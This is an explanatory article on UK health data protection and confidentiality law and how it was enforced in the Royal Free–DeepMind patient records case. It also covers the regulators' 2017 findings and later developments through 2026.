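# Health data enforcement and AI developers' access to patient records: from Royal Free and DeepMind to the NHS rules of 2026

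## Who may use NHS patient records, and who enforces the rules

The National Health Service (NHS) keeps medical records on almost everyone who lives in England, and technology companies have sought those records for years to build and test software, including artificial intelligence. Any use of identifiable patient records must comply with two bodies of law. Data protection law covers all personal information, and the duty of confidentiality, which judges developed case by case, covers what patients tell the people who treat them.

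The best-known British dispute over these rules began in 2015, when the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a hospital group, gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with data protection law. Regulators, courts and NHS bodies have handled several more cases since. Campaign groups, officials and the companies still disagree about how much these cases have changed what data AI developers can obtain or how they use it.

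### Data protection law

The Data Protection Act 1998 applied to the Royal Free's agreement. On 25 May 2018, the Data Protection Act 2018 repealed nearly all of the 1998 Act, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. After Brexit, the UK kept the regulation in domestic form as the UK GDPR, which now operates alongside the 2018 Act.

Both the old law and the new one distinguish controllers from processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data and is legally responsible for that use, while a processor handles the data only on the controller's instructions. If a hospital pays a software firm to store its X-rays, the hospital is the controller and the firm is the processor. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Sana Ali, 2026) describes the same arrangement in general practice, where the partners who run a GP surgery decide what to share and are ultimately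 legally accountable, while IT suppliers and cloud providers follow the surgery's instructions.

A controller needs a lawful ground for using personal data, and a further justification if the data concern health. But it does not need a separate ground to hand data to a processor, as Victoria Hordern explained in *Focus on Google DeepMind under the GDPR's Lens*, an August 2017 analysis from the law firm Hogan Lovells. A technology company acting as a hospital's processor can therefore receive records under the hospital's own legal justification. If the company in fact decides what to do with the records, it becomes a controller, whatever the contract calls it, and needs its own ground.

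Hospitals' legal grounds for using patient records narrowed in 2018. Under the 1998 Act, a public body could rely on its "legitimate interests" unless the harm to patients' privacy overrode them. The GDPR barred public authorities from relying on this ground when performing their tasks. Hordern doubted that consent could replace it, because the imbalance between a patient and a public hospital makes it hard to show that the patient agreed freely. Hospitals then had to rely mainly on specific legislation, or on a provision for medical care by people under a duty of professional secrecy. Hordern thought it "quite a stretch" to apply the care provision to DeepMind's staff if DeepMind were really a controller.

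These rules cover information about identifiable living people, so whether they apply depends largely on how much identifying detail a hospital removes from its records. If it replaces names and NHS numbers with codes and keeps the key, a researcher might see that patient 4471 had three abnormal blood tests, and the hospital could still look up who that is. Such data is pseudonymised, and it remains personal data for anyone able to re-identify the patients. If the hospital publishes only the number of people it treated for kidney injury last year, that figure is anonymised data, which falls outside data protection law.

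Removing names often does not hide a patient's identity. According to the Health Research Authority's *What is confidential patient information and why is it used?*, a patient can still be identified by a rare illness or by other data the recipient is likely to hold. The risk from other data is greater with a large technology company, which may already hold a lot of information about the same people, than with a university department.

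### Confidentiality, implied consent and section 251

Under the common-law duty, a person who receives information in confidence cannot normally disclose it without the patient's consent, even after the patient has died. For direct care, meaning the treatment of an individual patient by the people looking after them, the law treats consent as implied. An emergency doctor can therefore send a scan to a surgeon without asking the patient. NHS guidance on digital regulations bases implied consent on what the patient would reasonably expect and on membership of the direct care team. Research, planning and product testing fall outside direct care. A company that tries out a clinical app on a whole hospital's records can describe the work as care or as product testing, and that description determines whether anyone has to ask the patients for consent.

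Outside direct care, the NHS can share patient records if the patient explicitly consents, a court or statute requires disclosure, or an overriding public interest justifies it. NHS guidance treats the public interest route as exceptional and rarely a basis for sharing large volumes of information. No hospital could practically ask a million people one by one, so the realistic route for a dataset of that size is statutory approval, known in the NHS as "section 251 support".

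In 2001 Parliament created the power to lift the duty of confidentiality for medical purposes, and it re-enacted that power as section 251 of the NHS Act 2006. The Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002 set the working rules and allow a decision-maker to lift the duty temporarily. The Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG) advises on each application. The Health Research Authority then decides on research applications and the Health Secretary on the rest. NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, decides on releases of the data it holds, and by law it must pay careful attention to CAG's advice.

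Applicants have to show that the work is in the public interest, that anonymised information would not be enough, and that asking each patient for consent would be impractical. Research also needs approval from an ethics committee. NHS Digital, which used to run the service's national data systems, wrote in a guide for applicants that "The test is one of necessity, not convenience." Approval lifts only the duty of confidence, so data protection law still applies in full.

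John Parry argued in an opinion piece for the *Health Service Journal* that organisations could avoid the whole process, because pseudonymised data is "always an alternative to section 251". That holds only if the recipient cannot work out who the patients are. In those cases, pseudonymised records may give an AI developer nearly everything it wants without an application to CAG, because a model learns from sequences of diagnoses, tests and treatments, and patients' names add little.

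The duty of confidentiality may soon weaken. The Health Bill, which the government introduced in May 2026, would let ministers create a single patient record for everyone in England. The law firm Hill Dickinson notes in *The Single Patient Record* that regulations under the bill could set the duty aside when organisations use data in that record. The National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on the confidentiality of health and care data in England, asked MPs to remove the power. Written evidence to the bill committee from Eden Openly, a health-education platform, quotes her warning that it "would allow confidentiality to be removed from further processing of data" once the record held them. She proposed lifting the duty only for supplying information to the record. The bill had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by late October, according to the Health Foundation's *Briefing*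 (2026), and was still before Parliament on 1 December, when PoliticsHome published *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026).

### What each enforcer can do

The ICO could fine an organisation up to £500,000 under the 1998 Act. Section 55A, *Power of Commissioner to impose monetary penalty* (2017), limited fines to serious breaches of a kind likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The controller also had to have acted deliberately, or to have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach when it knew or should have known of the risk. The ICO could not base a fine on anything it learned through an audit.

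The *Information Commissioner's guidance about the issue of monetary penalties* (2015) explains how the ICO read those words. "Likely" meant a significant risk, even if the probability was below 50%. Modest distress to each person could count as substantial if enough people were affected, which is relevant to any transfer of records on the scale of a hospital trust. A controller could act deliberately without knowing that it was breaking the law. A privacy impact assessment, a written study of a project's privacy risks, counted as evidence that the controller had taken reasonable steps.

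The same guidance ruled out fines on data processors, so if a hospital broke the law by passing records to a company acting as its processor, the ICO could fine the hospital but not the company. Fines went to the Treasury. Short of a fine, the ICO could serve an enforcement notice (a formal order to put things right) or accept an undertaking (a signed promise from the organisation to correct the breach).

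The UK GDPR allows much larger fines than the earlier law. The ICO's *Data Protection Fining Guidance* (2024) gives the maximum for the more serious infringements as £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For other infringements it is £8.7 million or 2%. The regulator no longer applies the old distress threshold and instead weighs factors including the gravity of the infringement, the kind of data involved, whether the organisation was negligent, and any financial benefit it gained. Processors can now be fined too. Where a parent company exercises decisive influence over a subsidiary, the ICO calculates the maximum from the turnover of the whole group, so the subsidiary of a group with sales of £100 billion could face a fine of up to £4 billion. The regulator can also order an organisation to erase personal data, and fine it for refusing. Such an order does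 not settle what should happen to software that a company has already built or tested with the data.

These powers have been little used. By March 2024, almost six years after the new regime began, the ICO had imposed only around a dozen fines under it, according to HSF Kramer's *Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidelines on data protection fines* (2024). The Open Rights Group, a campaign group, claims in *Reset the ICO* that the ICO took "regulatory action" in one of the 25,582 complaints it received in 2024. Complaints range from the grave to the trivial, so that ratio is a poor guide to how the ICO treats serious breaches.

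On 30 September 2026 the Information Commission, which has a board, replaced the ICO, where a single commissioner had held all authority. The transfer did not alter the regulator's powers, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), an announcement by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). On 5 February the regulator had gained the power to make a controller or processor commission a report from a third party, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions on new investigatory powers for Information Commissioner* (2026). In late November ministers appointed the barrister Karon Monaghan to review the Commission's culture, accountability and governance, DCMS announced in *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026).

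The National Data Guardian has no power to fine anyone. When the government created the post in 2014, the Health Secretary promised that its first holder, Dame Fiona Caldicott, would "hold organisations to account if there is any cause for concern" (quoted in medConfidential, *Proposed Amendment Statutory NDG*, 2014). In 2018, an MP speaking for a bill to put the post on a statutory basis said the intention was not to create another regulator. The MP also opposed making organisations publish their responses to the Guardian's advice, partly because such a duty would be ineffective without sanctions (Parallel Parliament, 2018). The National Data Guardian's *NDG annual report 2024-25* (2025) describes the job as giving "clear, principled advice". The Guardian tries to persuade but does not always succeed. Her proposed change to the Health Bill was on the Commons committee's amendment paper,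 but the committee approved the clause without voting on it.

Patients can also go to court themselves. The *Data Protection Act 1998* gave individuals a right to compensation from a controller that broke the rules (section 13) and let courts order the erasure or destruction of data (section 14). Patients can separately sue a hospital or a company for breach of confidence or misuse of private information. But as Eden Openly told MPs, "Confidentiality, once lost, cannot be fully restored by a later remedy." Courts act only when somebody brings a case, usually after the disclosure has happened.

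### Public trust and the developer's need for data

Public confidence in NHS data projects was already low when the DeepMind agreement came to light in spring 2016. In 2013 NHS England had launched care.data, a plan to copy GP records from across England into a central database, link them to hospital records and make them available for purposes beyond patients' own care. Critics objected that patients knew too little about the plan and that companies might obtain the data, and NHS England paused it in early 2014. That May, a medConfidential (2014) briefing for peers said that an official register of past data releases was incomplete, and cited a newspaper report in which a Conservative MP said that patient data had ended up on Google's servers. The government closed care.data in July 2016. In 2018 an MP told the committee on the National Data Guardian bill that NHS data use carried "high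 levels of suspicion among patients" (Parallel Parliament, *Health and Social Care (National Data Guardian) Bill Debate*, 2018). Understanding Patient Data (2026), which tracks policy on health records, still lists care.data among the projects that made the public wary.

Rules about access affect AI developers only as far as developers need the records. Hospitals and the NHS hold detailed medical histories that companies cannot collect from the open web, so whoever controls the records can refuse a company or bargain with it. How much developers need the records is harder to establish. DeepMind built its kidney app, Streams, with synthetic data. The Royal Free argued that safety testing required real patients' information, but the trust was defending its own conduct at the time, and its argument concerned one stage of one product. A frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable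 general-purpose AI models, could probably lose all access to NHS records and carry on with most of its business, though it would find it much harder to sell a tool for British hospitals.

Four questions help to show what enforcement did to a developer in any given case:

- Did the rules stop it from getting the records?
- Did they set conditions on its access, for example by making it work inside a secure data environment, a controlled computer system that records do not leave, or by excluding patients who had registered a national data opt-out?
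- Did anyone punish a breach, and did the punishment fall on the developer or on the hospital?
- Did the developer have to give up what it had gained, whether that was the records themselves or the software it had made with them?

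## The Royal Free's 2015 agreement with DeepMind

In July 2015 clinicians from the Royal Free approached DeepMind about software to catch acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that hospital staff often notice late. DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before, had never delivered a healthcare product. Within three months the two sides had an eight-page "information sharing agreement". In *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017), Julia Powles, a legal academic at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson, the journalist who had first reported the agreement, reconstructed the deal from that document and from freedom of information requests.

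### What the agreement allowed

The trust made the agreement with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind, and DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman signed it for the company. Powles and Hodson date it to 29 September 2015, while a file list in the National Data Guardian's *Freedom of Information Request* (2017) gives 30 September. The agreement was due to run for two years, with the trust as controller and DeepMind as its processor.

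The agreement let Google build tools for analysis, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", as well as kidney alerts. It also envisaged a trial platform, Patient Rescue, through which hospitals could buy in data analysis. No clause ruled out artificial intelligence. In a 2024 judgment on a lawsuit brought by patients, the Court of Appeal recorded that the companies had a contractual right to use the data for more than direct care, including to develop capabilities that might help them commercially, according to Sprintlaw's summary, *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor*.

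The agreement did contain limits, which DeepMind listed in a letter to the journal *Health and Technology*. The journal's editor printed the letter in full in *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018). Only staff appointed by DeepMind and Google UK could see the data, which could not leave the European Economic Area. The trust could inspect DeepMind's premises. DeepMind had to follow the trust's instructions and use the data only "to provide the services under this Agreement". The agreement defined those services broadly, which weakened this last limit.

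On 28 January 2016 the trust and DeepMind also signed a memorandum of understanding that was not legally binding. They proposed tools to predict deterioration, death and readmission, to manage beds, and to read the heart traces of babies during labour. Each project was to have its own contract. The trust hoped for "reputational gain" from the alliance. Powles and Hodson concluded from the memorandum that DeepMind mainly wanted data for machine learning research.

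### The records and where they went

medConfidential (2016), in a timeline of the affair, reproduced the agreement's list of data. The records identified patients, and they came in two streams:

- a live feed of test results, in the format that hospital computer systems use to exchange messages;
- records of completed inpatient stays, critical care, and accident and emergency visits, drawn from the files that hospitals prepare for the Secondary Uses Service, a national NHS database for purposes such as planning and payment.

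The trust also agreed to supply the previous five years of all this data, "to aid service evaluation and audit of the new product". medConfidential accepted that doctors needed current test results for direct care, but objected to the second stream and to the five-year history.

The records included demographic details and coded diagnoses and procedures. They covered people who had attended the trust's hospitals between 29 September 2010 and 29 September 2015, as well as people whose blood tests its laboratories had processed. A patient whose GP sent a sample to the Royal Free could therefore be in the dataset without having visited the hospital.

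The usual figure for the transfer is 1.6 million. The ICO described about 1.6 million "partial" records, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. Powles and Hodson could not establish the exact number. They cited an NHS web page that gave 1.6 million as the trust's number of patients in a single year, which is hard to reconcile with a dataset covering five years.

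Powles and Hodson, relying on the trust's answer to an information request, say the transfer began on 18 November 2015. The Court of Appeal dated the bulk transfer to October and said the live feed continued until 29 September 2017. The data went to a commercial data centre in London. Royal Free London explained in *Request for information* (2016), its letter of 1 July to the National Data Guardian, that DeepMind ran the server space there and Google UK held the contract with the data centre's owner.

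No regulator had to approve the transfer. The only outside check was the NHS's "information governance toolkit", a form on which organisations assess their own data security. NHS Digital reviewed DeepMind's form in December 2015, after the data had moved, and later inspected the data centre, but it had no remit to consider whether DeepMind should have had the records.

### How Streams worked

The app that came out of the agreement, Streams, handled a blood test in five steps:

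1. A laboratory measured the patient's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood.
2. The result reached DeepMind's servers through the live feed.
3. Software on the servers applied NHS England's kidney injury algorithm, which compares a new result with the patient's results from the past year. A result one and a half times the patient's usual level is enough to raise an alert.
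4. Streams sent the alert to a clinician's phone.
5. The clinician could open the patient's earlier results, diagnoses and procedures on the same screen and decide what to do.

Streams used a fixed set of rules rather than machine learning. NHS England had published the rules in June 2014 for hospitals across the country. Hugh Montgomery, a professor of medicine who advised DeepMind, told the BBC that under the existing arrangements somebody had to look for the result and recognise what it meant. Streams was meant to solve that problem. It could not correct errors in the rules, which DeepMind acknowledged missed some cases and flagged some healthy patients.

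DeepMind planned a separate machine learning project to predict kidney injury and other deterioration, and took a first step towards ethics approval in November 2015. The trust wrote in July 2016 that this research had not begun and would use only anonymised or pseudonymised data. It also wrote that nobody had used the historical records in Streams for machine learning or to improve the app. These assurances came from the parties themselves, and Powles and Hodson had no evidence against them but could not check them.

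### How many patients could have had an alert

During testing, Streams raised alerts only for inpatients and emergency patients at the Royal Free Hospital, one of the trust's three main sites. Royal Free London listed three tests totalling 13 days: 14–16 December 2015, 6–12 February 2016 and 9–11 May 2016. A trust spokesman said no more than six clinicians used the app in any one test.

Published figures allow a rough estimate of how many people those tests could have helped. The NHS page put the trust's patients at 1.6 million a year, which must include outpatients. That is about 57,000 people in 13 days if they were spread evenly over the year. Kidney injury affects one in six inpatients, according to Royal Free London's *New app helping improve patient care*. If all 57,000 had been inpatients at the right hospital, about 9,500 would have had a kidney injury, or 0.6% of the 1.6 million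 records. The abstract of *Service evaluation of the implementation of a digitally-enabled care pathway* (2017) gives a rate of up to 20% of acute admissions, which would raise the total to up to 11,400.

The real number must have been much smaller, since most of those 57,000 people were outpatients or went to other sites. If the Royal Free Hospital admitted 250 people a day, a figure assumed only for illustration, it would have admitted 3,250 during the tests, and about 540 of them would have had a kidney injury. That is roughly one for every 3,000 records DeepMind held.

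The app needed more records than those that triggered alerts, because it had to check every new blood result, including normal ones. But even 57,000 is less than 4% of 1.6 million. The other records belonged to people who did not come to the hospital on those days and so could not have triggered an alert. The algorithm also needed only one year of creatinine results, but the trust had sent five years of many other kinds of data. The trust explained that doctors look further back, for example for an earlier kidney transplant.

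The trust's best argument for loading everyone's records was that it could not know in advance which patients would arrive. This argument applies much better to a working system than to a short test. In its July letter, the trust warned of "avoidable harm" if a doctor lacked a patient's history "once Streams is fully deployed". By the trust's own account, nobody relied on Streams for care during the tests.

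### How the deal became public

DeepMind and the trust announced Streams on 24 February 2016. medConfidential found no public mention of the historical records at that point. The trust's board minutes, published in April, described a partnership to develop "artificial intelligence healthcare products". On 29 April *New Scientist* published the agreement, obtained through a freedom of information request, and on 4 May the story was on the front page of the *Daily Mail*.

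The first reports treated the project as research, and critics asked why it lacked research approval. On 4 May Montgomery told BBC radio that it was direct care. A trust spokesman told the news site TechCrunch the same day that "the only thing this data is for is direct patient care". The direct care explanation answered the question about research approval, but medConfidential asked what direct care the trust was giving to people who had never had a blood test there and would never return.

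DeepMind's public defence did not always match the facts. Suleyman was quoted as saying the data was anonymised, though a picture of Streams on DeepMind's website showed a name and an NHS number. He also cited DeepMind's self-assessed score of 100% on the NHS security toolkit.

ITPro's *Google's DeepMind can read 1.6 million NHS patients' records* reported Google's explanation that the app needed every patient's data because the trust did not keep kidney patients' data separately. In May the trust pointed out that patients could opt out, but it had not told them about the transfer when it happened about six months earlier. The third test of Streams began on 9 May, ten days after the *New Scientist* article.

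### The National Data Guardian's letters

On 12 May, when the ICO was already making enquiries, Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, wrote to the trust's chief executive, David Sloman. She invited the trust and the company to explain the project to her advisory panel (Caldicott, 2016, *Google DeepMind*), and they did so on 26 May. She sent written questions on 13 June.

Stephen Powis, the trust's medical director, replied on 1 July. He argued that clinicians' use of Streams was direct care, that DeepMind was only a processor, and that the transfer was "both necessary and proportionate". He added that NHS safety rules required hospitals to test new systems on live data before relying on them. He wrote that the trust was still "looking into the best way" to tell patients through the privacy statement on its website.

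Caldicott asked for more information on 26 August. On 12 October she wrote to the Information Commissioner and to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices. *Response to DeepMind* (Powles and Hodson, 2018) quotes her view that the contract appeared "to contain elements of a data sharing agreement" between two controllers and so lacked some necessary controls. If she was right, the trust's claim that DeepMind was only a processor was in doubt.

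The trust answered the August letter on 25 November. Royal Free London's *Request for Information* (2016) described leaflets, posters and a planned animation to tell patients how it used their data. Six months after the first meeting, the trust also asked when Caldicott would finish.

The National Data Guardian gave her view on 16 December 2016 in *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016). She wrote that developing new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", even if the finished product would provide it. She did not believe that patients would reasonably have expected this disclosure, so implied consent did not cover it. Her reasoning removed the main justification for holding the records during testing, but she could not order DeepMind to delete anything. She left the case to the ICO, which ruled against the trust in July 2017.

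The public could not read most of this at the time. Someone requested the letters on 19 December 2016, but the National Data Guardian's office withheld them while the ICO was investigating, according to the office's *FOI release*.

### The contracts of November 2016

On 10 November 2016, before Caldicott gave her view, the trust terminated the 2015 agreement ten months early and signed two new contracts with DeepMind Technologies Limited, one covering the services and the other the handling of data. The partnership was to last five years. DeepMind published both contracts with some redactions.

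In the letter that Kun printed, DeepMind said the new terms expressly restricted combining the data with other data or disclosing it, and set out how the data moved and who oversaw its use. Digital Health's *Google DeepMind and Royal Free in five-year deal* reported that the trust would be able to see who had used the data and how, and that nine independent reviewers appointed by DeepMind would also have a role. The data would be "similar" to the data in the first trial. Phil Booth of medConfidential objected that Google would still get records of every patient from the previous five years.

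Publicity and regulators' questions had brought tighter conditions but had not reduced the flow of records. DeepMind said that some of the new controls went beyond what the law required. Powles and Hodson took the early termination as a sign that the parties knew the first agreement was untenable and possibly unlawful. The timing suggests outside pressure, but it does not prove that either side thought it had broken the law.

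A week later, on 17 November, the trust completed a new privacy impact assessment, 11 months after testing had begun. The trust had started an earlier assessment on 8 October 2015, just after signing the first agreement, but according to Powles and Hodson it did not consider the five years of historical records or the patients who would never have the relevant blood test. DeepMind replied that parties often have to settle the terms of a project before they can assess its risks. That could explain why the assessment came after the signing, but not why the trust sent the historical records before anyone had assessed the risks of sending them.

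### Powles and Hodson against DeepMind

Powles and Hodson published their paper in March 2017. On 15 May, six DeepMind staff and advisers, including Montgomery, sent the journal a list of 37 alleged errors and unsupported statements, along with complaints about the paper's use of sources. The trust did not sign the letter. The journal left the paper in place and in April 2018 printed the complaint with Powles and Hodson's answers.

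Much of the dispute was about how much data Streams needed. Powles and Hodson argued that five-sixths of patients would never have a kidney injury, and that the dataset included people who had died or had come in once with a broken bone. The five-sixths figure understated their case, because the one-in-six rate behind it covers only inpatients. DeepMind answered that any hospital record system keeps data on past patients in case they return, and that broken bones can matter because a quarter of elderly patients with a hip fracture develop a kidney injury. Powles and Hodson replied that Streams was an alert app at the time, not a record system, and that the same logic would entitle any app supplier to the whole NHS's records. DeepMind's argument was reasonable for a system in daily use, but weak as a justification for keeping everyone's records through a year that included 13 days of testing.

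Powles and Hodson had proposed a narrower design, in which DeepMind would fetch a patient's history only after that patient had the blood test. DeepMind said this "would not be a clinically safe proposition" and that kidney specialists at the trust had asked for all five years. Powles and Hodson replied that they were judging the deal against the law, not clinical opinion. Neither side showed whether the trust's computers could have supplied records quickly enough on request, which would have largely settled whether the bulk transfer was necessary.

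Powles and Hodson's paper treated direct care as if DeepMind needed its own care relationship with each patient. DeepMind correctly replied that a processor relies on the hospital's relationship with the patient, but this defence works only if DeepMind was a processor. DeepMind argued that it was by listing seven decisions that ICO guidance reserves for a controller, such as whose data to collect and how long to keep it, and saying that the trust made all of them. Powles and Hodson responded that when they later asked the trust for the instructions it had given DeepMind, it could produce only the original agreement. The ICO nevertheless treated DeepMind as a processor in 2017.

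Powles and Hodson wrote that nothing in the contract limited DeepMind to the trust's instructions or stopped Google from linking the records to its own data. They were wrong on the first point, because the contract barred DeepMind from acting without the trust's instructions. DeepMind argued that this general ban protected patients better than a list of forbidden uses would, and that it would have made any link to Google accounts illegal. Powles and Hodson did not allege that Google had made such a link, but they wanted the contract to prohibit it explicitly.

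They had to concede a point about medical device rules. Their paper said that DeepMind should have registered Streams with the MHRA before testing it, but in May 2017 the MHRA told them that testing had not required registration. The MHRA's disclosure also contained emails in which a DeepMind clinician argued that Streams was not a medical device. An MHRA official disagreed, and DeepMind then registered it.

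DeepMind had little answer to the complaint that nobody had told the patients. It called the complaint misleading, saying that routine clinical software does not require consent and that a hospital could not practically ask so many people. But a hospital can inform patients without asking their permission. Powles and Hodson cited Connecting Care, a shared records project in and around Bristol, which had written to everyone in the area and let them opt out.

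Powles and Hodson accepted that they had no evidence against DeepMind's statement that it had built Streams with simulated data. They asked why, in that case, the company had needed 1.6 million real records for more than a year before Streams went into use in early 2017.

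## What the regulators found in 2017 and what they ordered

By July 2017 the National Data Guardian and the ICO had both concluded that the Royal Free had no proper legal basis for giving DeepMind 1.6 million patients' records to test an app. Dame Fiona Caldicott, the Guardian, could not enforce her view. The ICO had the power to fine the trust or order changes, but it asked the trust to sign an undertaking instead, and DeepMind kept the records.

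### Why testing was not direct care

Caldicott had told the trust in December 2016 that developing new technology was not direct care. The trust sent further explanations, but she reached the same conclusion in her reply of 20 February 2017. Clinicians could not rely on Streams while the trust was still testing it, so she wrote that any help it gave patients was "limited and secondary to the purpose of the data transfer", a phrase the National Data Guardian (2018) later repeated to the ICO. NHS practice allows implied consent for direct care and for local clinical audit. In her view the transfer served neither purpose, so the trust needed another legal basis.

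The trust's own description of the tests supported her, because it was closer to a description of product development than of treatment. In its letter of July 2016, Royal Free London wrote that it had tested a prototype on a small scale, with a focus on "refining the design and functionality of the application".

The trust could fairly object that hospitals have to test software before doctors depend on it. If testing never counts as care, every hospital needs a separate legal basis each time it tries out a new system on real patients. Royal Free London's *Statement re DeepMind data processing agreement* pointed out that Caldicott accepted that testing was important and that hospitals needed clearer guidance. She said only that implied consent did not permit testing with real records, not that hospitals could never do it. A trial on a few wards might have relied on patients' explicit consent,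 which was impractical for 1.6 million people.

Sky News made Dame Caldicott's February letter public in May, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017). The trust replied that the testing was over and that she had raised no issue with how Streams now worked. Clinicians had been using Streams to treat patients since January, so the argument from direct care was much stronger than it had been during the tests.

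In October 2016, Caldicott told Elizabeth Denham, the new Information Commissioner, that she wanted the trust to resolve the legal problems before going any further, consider retrieving the records from DeepMind, and suspend the monthly updates (National Data Guardian, *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind*, 2016). The trust was not yet using the app, so these steps would not have interrupted anyone's care. Denham asked that the ICO take the lead, and Caldicott's December letter to the trust left the suggestions out. The trust began using Streams the next month.

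### The ICO's four findings

Denham sent the trust her conclusions on 3 July 2017. They covered the tests of 2015 and 2016, not the live service. She found that the trust had broken principles one, three, six and seven of the eight in the Data Protection Act 1998 (Mishcon de Reya, *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine*, 2017).

Principle one required organisations to use personal data fairly and lawfully. They had to tell people how they used it and, for health records, meet at least one condition from the Act's list for all personal data and one from its list for sensitive data. Denham found that someone who had visited the Royal Free's emergency department in the previous five years would not have expected another organisation to receive their records to test a mobile app, as Inside Privacy reported. The trust had not told patients enough, and it had not shown that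 any condition allowed it to share their records without consent. Lewis Silkin's *Could a timely PIA have helped save the Royal Free* (2017) adds that Denham, after consulting Caldicott, thought a breach of confidence likely. This also counted against the trust under data protection law, because using data in breach of confidence is unlawful.

To comply, the trust would have had to tell patients about DeepMind and the tests before sending any records, and to have either their consent or a legal ground that covered testing. Section 251 support could have lifted the duty of confidence, but the trust would have had to explain why it could not use anonymised information.

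Under principle three, personal data had to be adequate, relevant and not excessive for the purpose. In the ICO blog post *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, Denham wrote that the trust had not persuaded her that testing the app required 1.6 million records. She put the burden on the trust to justify the number and did not say what number would have been acceptable. Mishcon de Reya pointed out that she was judging how many patients the trust had included, rather than how much it had disclosed about each one. The Act did not specify which of the two mattered.

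Compliance would have meant sending only the records that the tests needed. Two hospital trusts in Somerset that later worked with DeepMind selected records by clinical relevance. Basu and Guinchard (2020), in *Restoring Trust into the NHS*, reported that one trust, Yeovil, sent only five years of records for patients from the previous six months, and could add other patients if they came to need the app. Yeovil's computer systems may have made this easier, but its choice shows that the app itself did not need every patient's record.

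Principle six protected people's legal rights over their data, including the right under section 10 of the Act to object to uses likely to cause them substantial and unwarranted damage or distress. Patients who did not know about the transfer could not object to it. The trust could have complied by publicising the project and offering an opt-out before the first records moved. An opt-out open to everyone would have protected patients better than the Act required, because a patient who objected only out of dislike for Google would probably not have met the section 10 test.

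Principle seven, on security, required a written contract with any processor. The trust had one, but Denham concluded that its terms did not do enough to minimise the data DeepMind handled or to restrict what the company could do with them. She was also concerned that the trust had not assessed the privacy risks in advance, and wrote in her blog post that it assessed them "only after Google DeepMind had already been given patient data". She evidently did not count the partial assessment the trust had begun in October 2015. A compliant contract would have specified the tests and the data they required, and a full assessment beforehand might have revealed the other three problems.

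### The undertaking

Denham asked the trust to sign an undertaking. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), a press release, lists four requirements:

- establish a proper legal basis for the DeepMind project and for any future trials;
- set out how the trust would meet its duty of confidence in any future trial involving personal data;
- complete a privacy impact assessment, with specific steps to ensure transparency;
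- commission an audit of the trial and share the results with the ICO, which could publish them.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017), DeepMind also committed to the audit. The ICO acknowledged in its press release that an undertaking was not a statutory power. If the trust had broken its promise, the ICO would have needed to use its formal powers, such as an enforcement notice, to make it comply.

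None of the four requirements reduced the data that DeepMind held. The trust could keep using patients' records in Streams while it made the changes, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*. Denham wrote that she had "every confidence" the trust could comply and continue its work. An order in July 2017 to remove the data would have shut down a service that clinicians had used for about six months. The ICO had begun its enquiries in May 2016, eight months before the service started.

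### Whether the ICO could have imposed a fine

The ICO did not explain in its press release why it had not fined the trust. Under the legal test, a fine would have depended mainly on whether the breach was likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and whether the trust had acted deliberately or failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

Lawyers disagreed about the case for a fine. Mishcon de Reya thought one might have expected a fine close to the maximum, given the number of records and the sensitivity of the data. A&O Shearman found it hard to see how the breach could have met the distress test.

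The distress test was easier to meet than A&O Shearman suggested, because the ICO's guidance counted modest distress if enough people suffered it, and the trust had sent the records of 1.6 million patients. But nobody had shown that the records had leaked or that Google had used them for anything else. The ICO would have had to argue that patients were likely to suffer distress merely from learning that a Google company held their records. This argument was plausible, especially for patients with stigmatised conditions, but it was the weakest part of the case.

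The evidence on the trust's state of mind was mixed. The trust had sent the records on purpose and without a full privacy assessment, the main evidence of reasonable steps mentioned in the guidance. However, it said it had consulted the Act and ICO guidance when it drafted the contract, and Caldicott agreed that guidance on testing was inadequate. A fine was therefore legally possible, but the trust would have had reasonable grounds for an appeal.

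Even the maximum fine of £500,000 would have come to about 31p per patient. The trust would have paid it from its own budget, at no cost to DeepMind.

The campaign group medConfidential (2017) wanted the ICO to penalise DeepMind, and argued in a submission that the company should not receive the usual reduction in penalty for correcting a breach promptly, because it had refused to acknowledge the problem. But the ICO did not fine processors, so it could have fined DeepMind only if it had first decided that the company was a controller.

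### Whether DeepMind was only a processor

Denham decided that DeepMind was only a processor, and she told the trust that it had "retained its data controller responsibilities throughout my office's investigation". The ICO made no finding against DeepMind. Under the 1998 Act, a processor's legal duties came almost entirely from its contract with the controller. Basu and Guinchard quote ICO guidance that in general "data processors are not directly subject to the Act".

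A&O Shearman defended the decision. Nobody had suggested that DeepMind had used the records for anything except testing and running Streams for the trust. The firm called DeepMind's role "in many ways, a red herring", because the trust would have broken most of the same rules if it had built and tested the app itself. That is largely right about the number of records and the failure to inform patients, but it does not apply to the inadequate contract. Denham's reasoning about patients' expectations also depended partly on an outside company having received the records.

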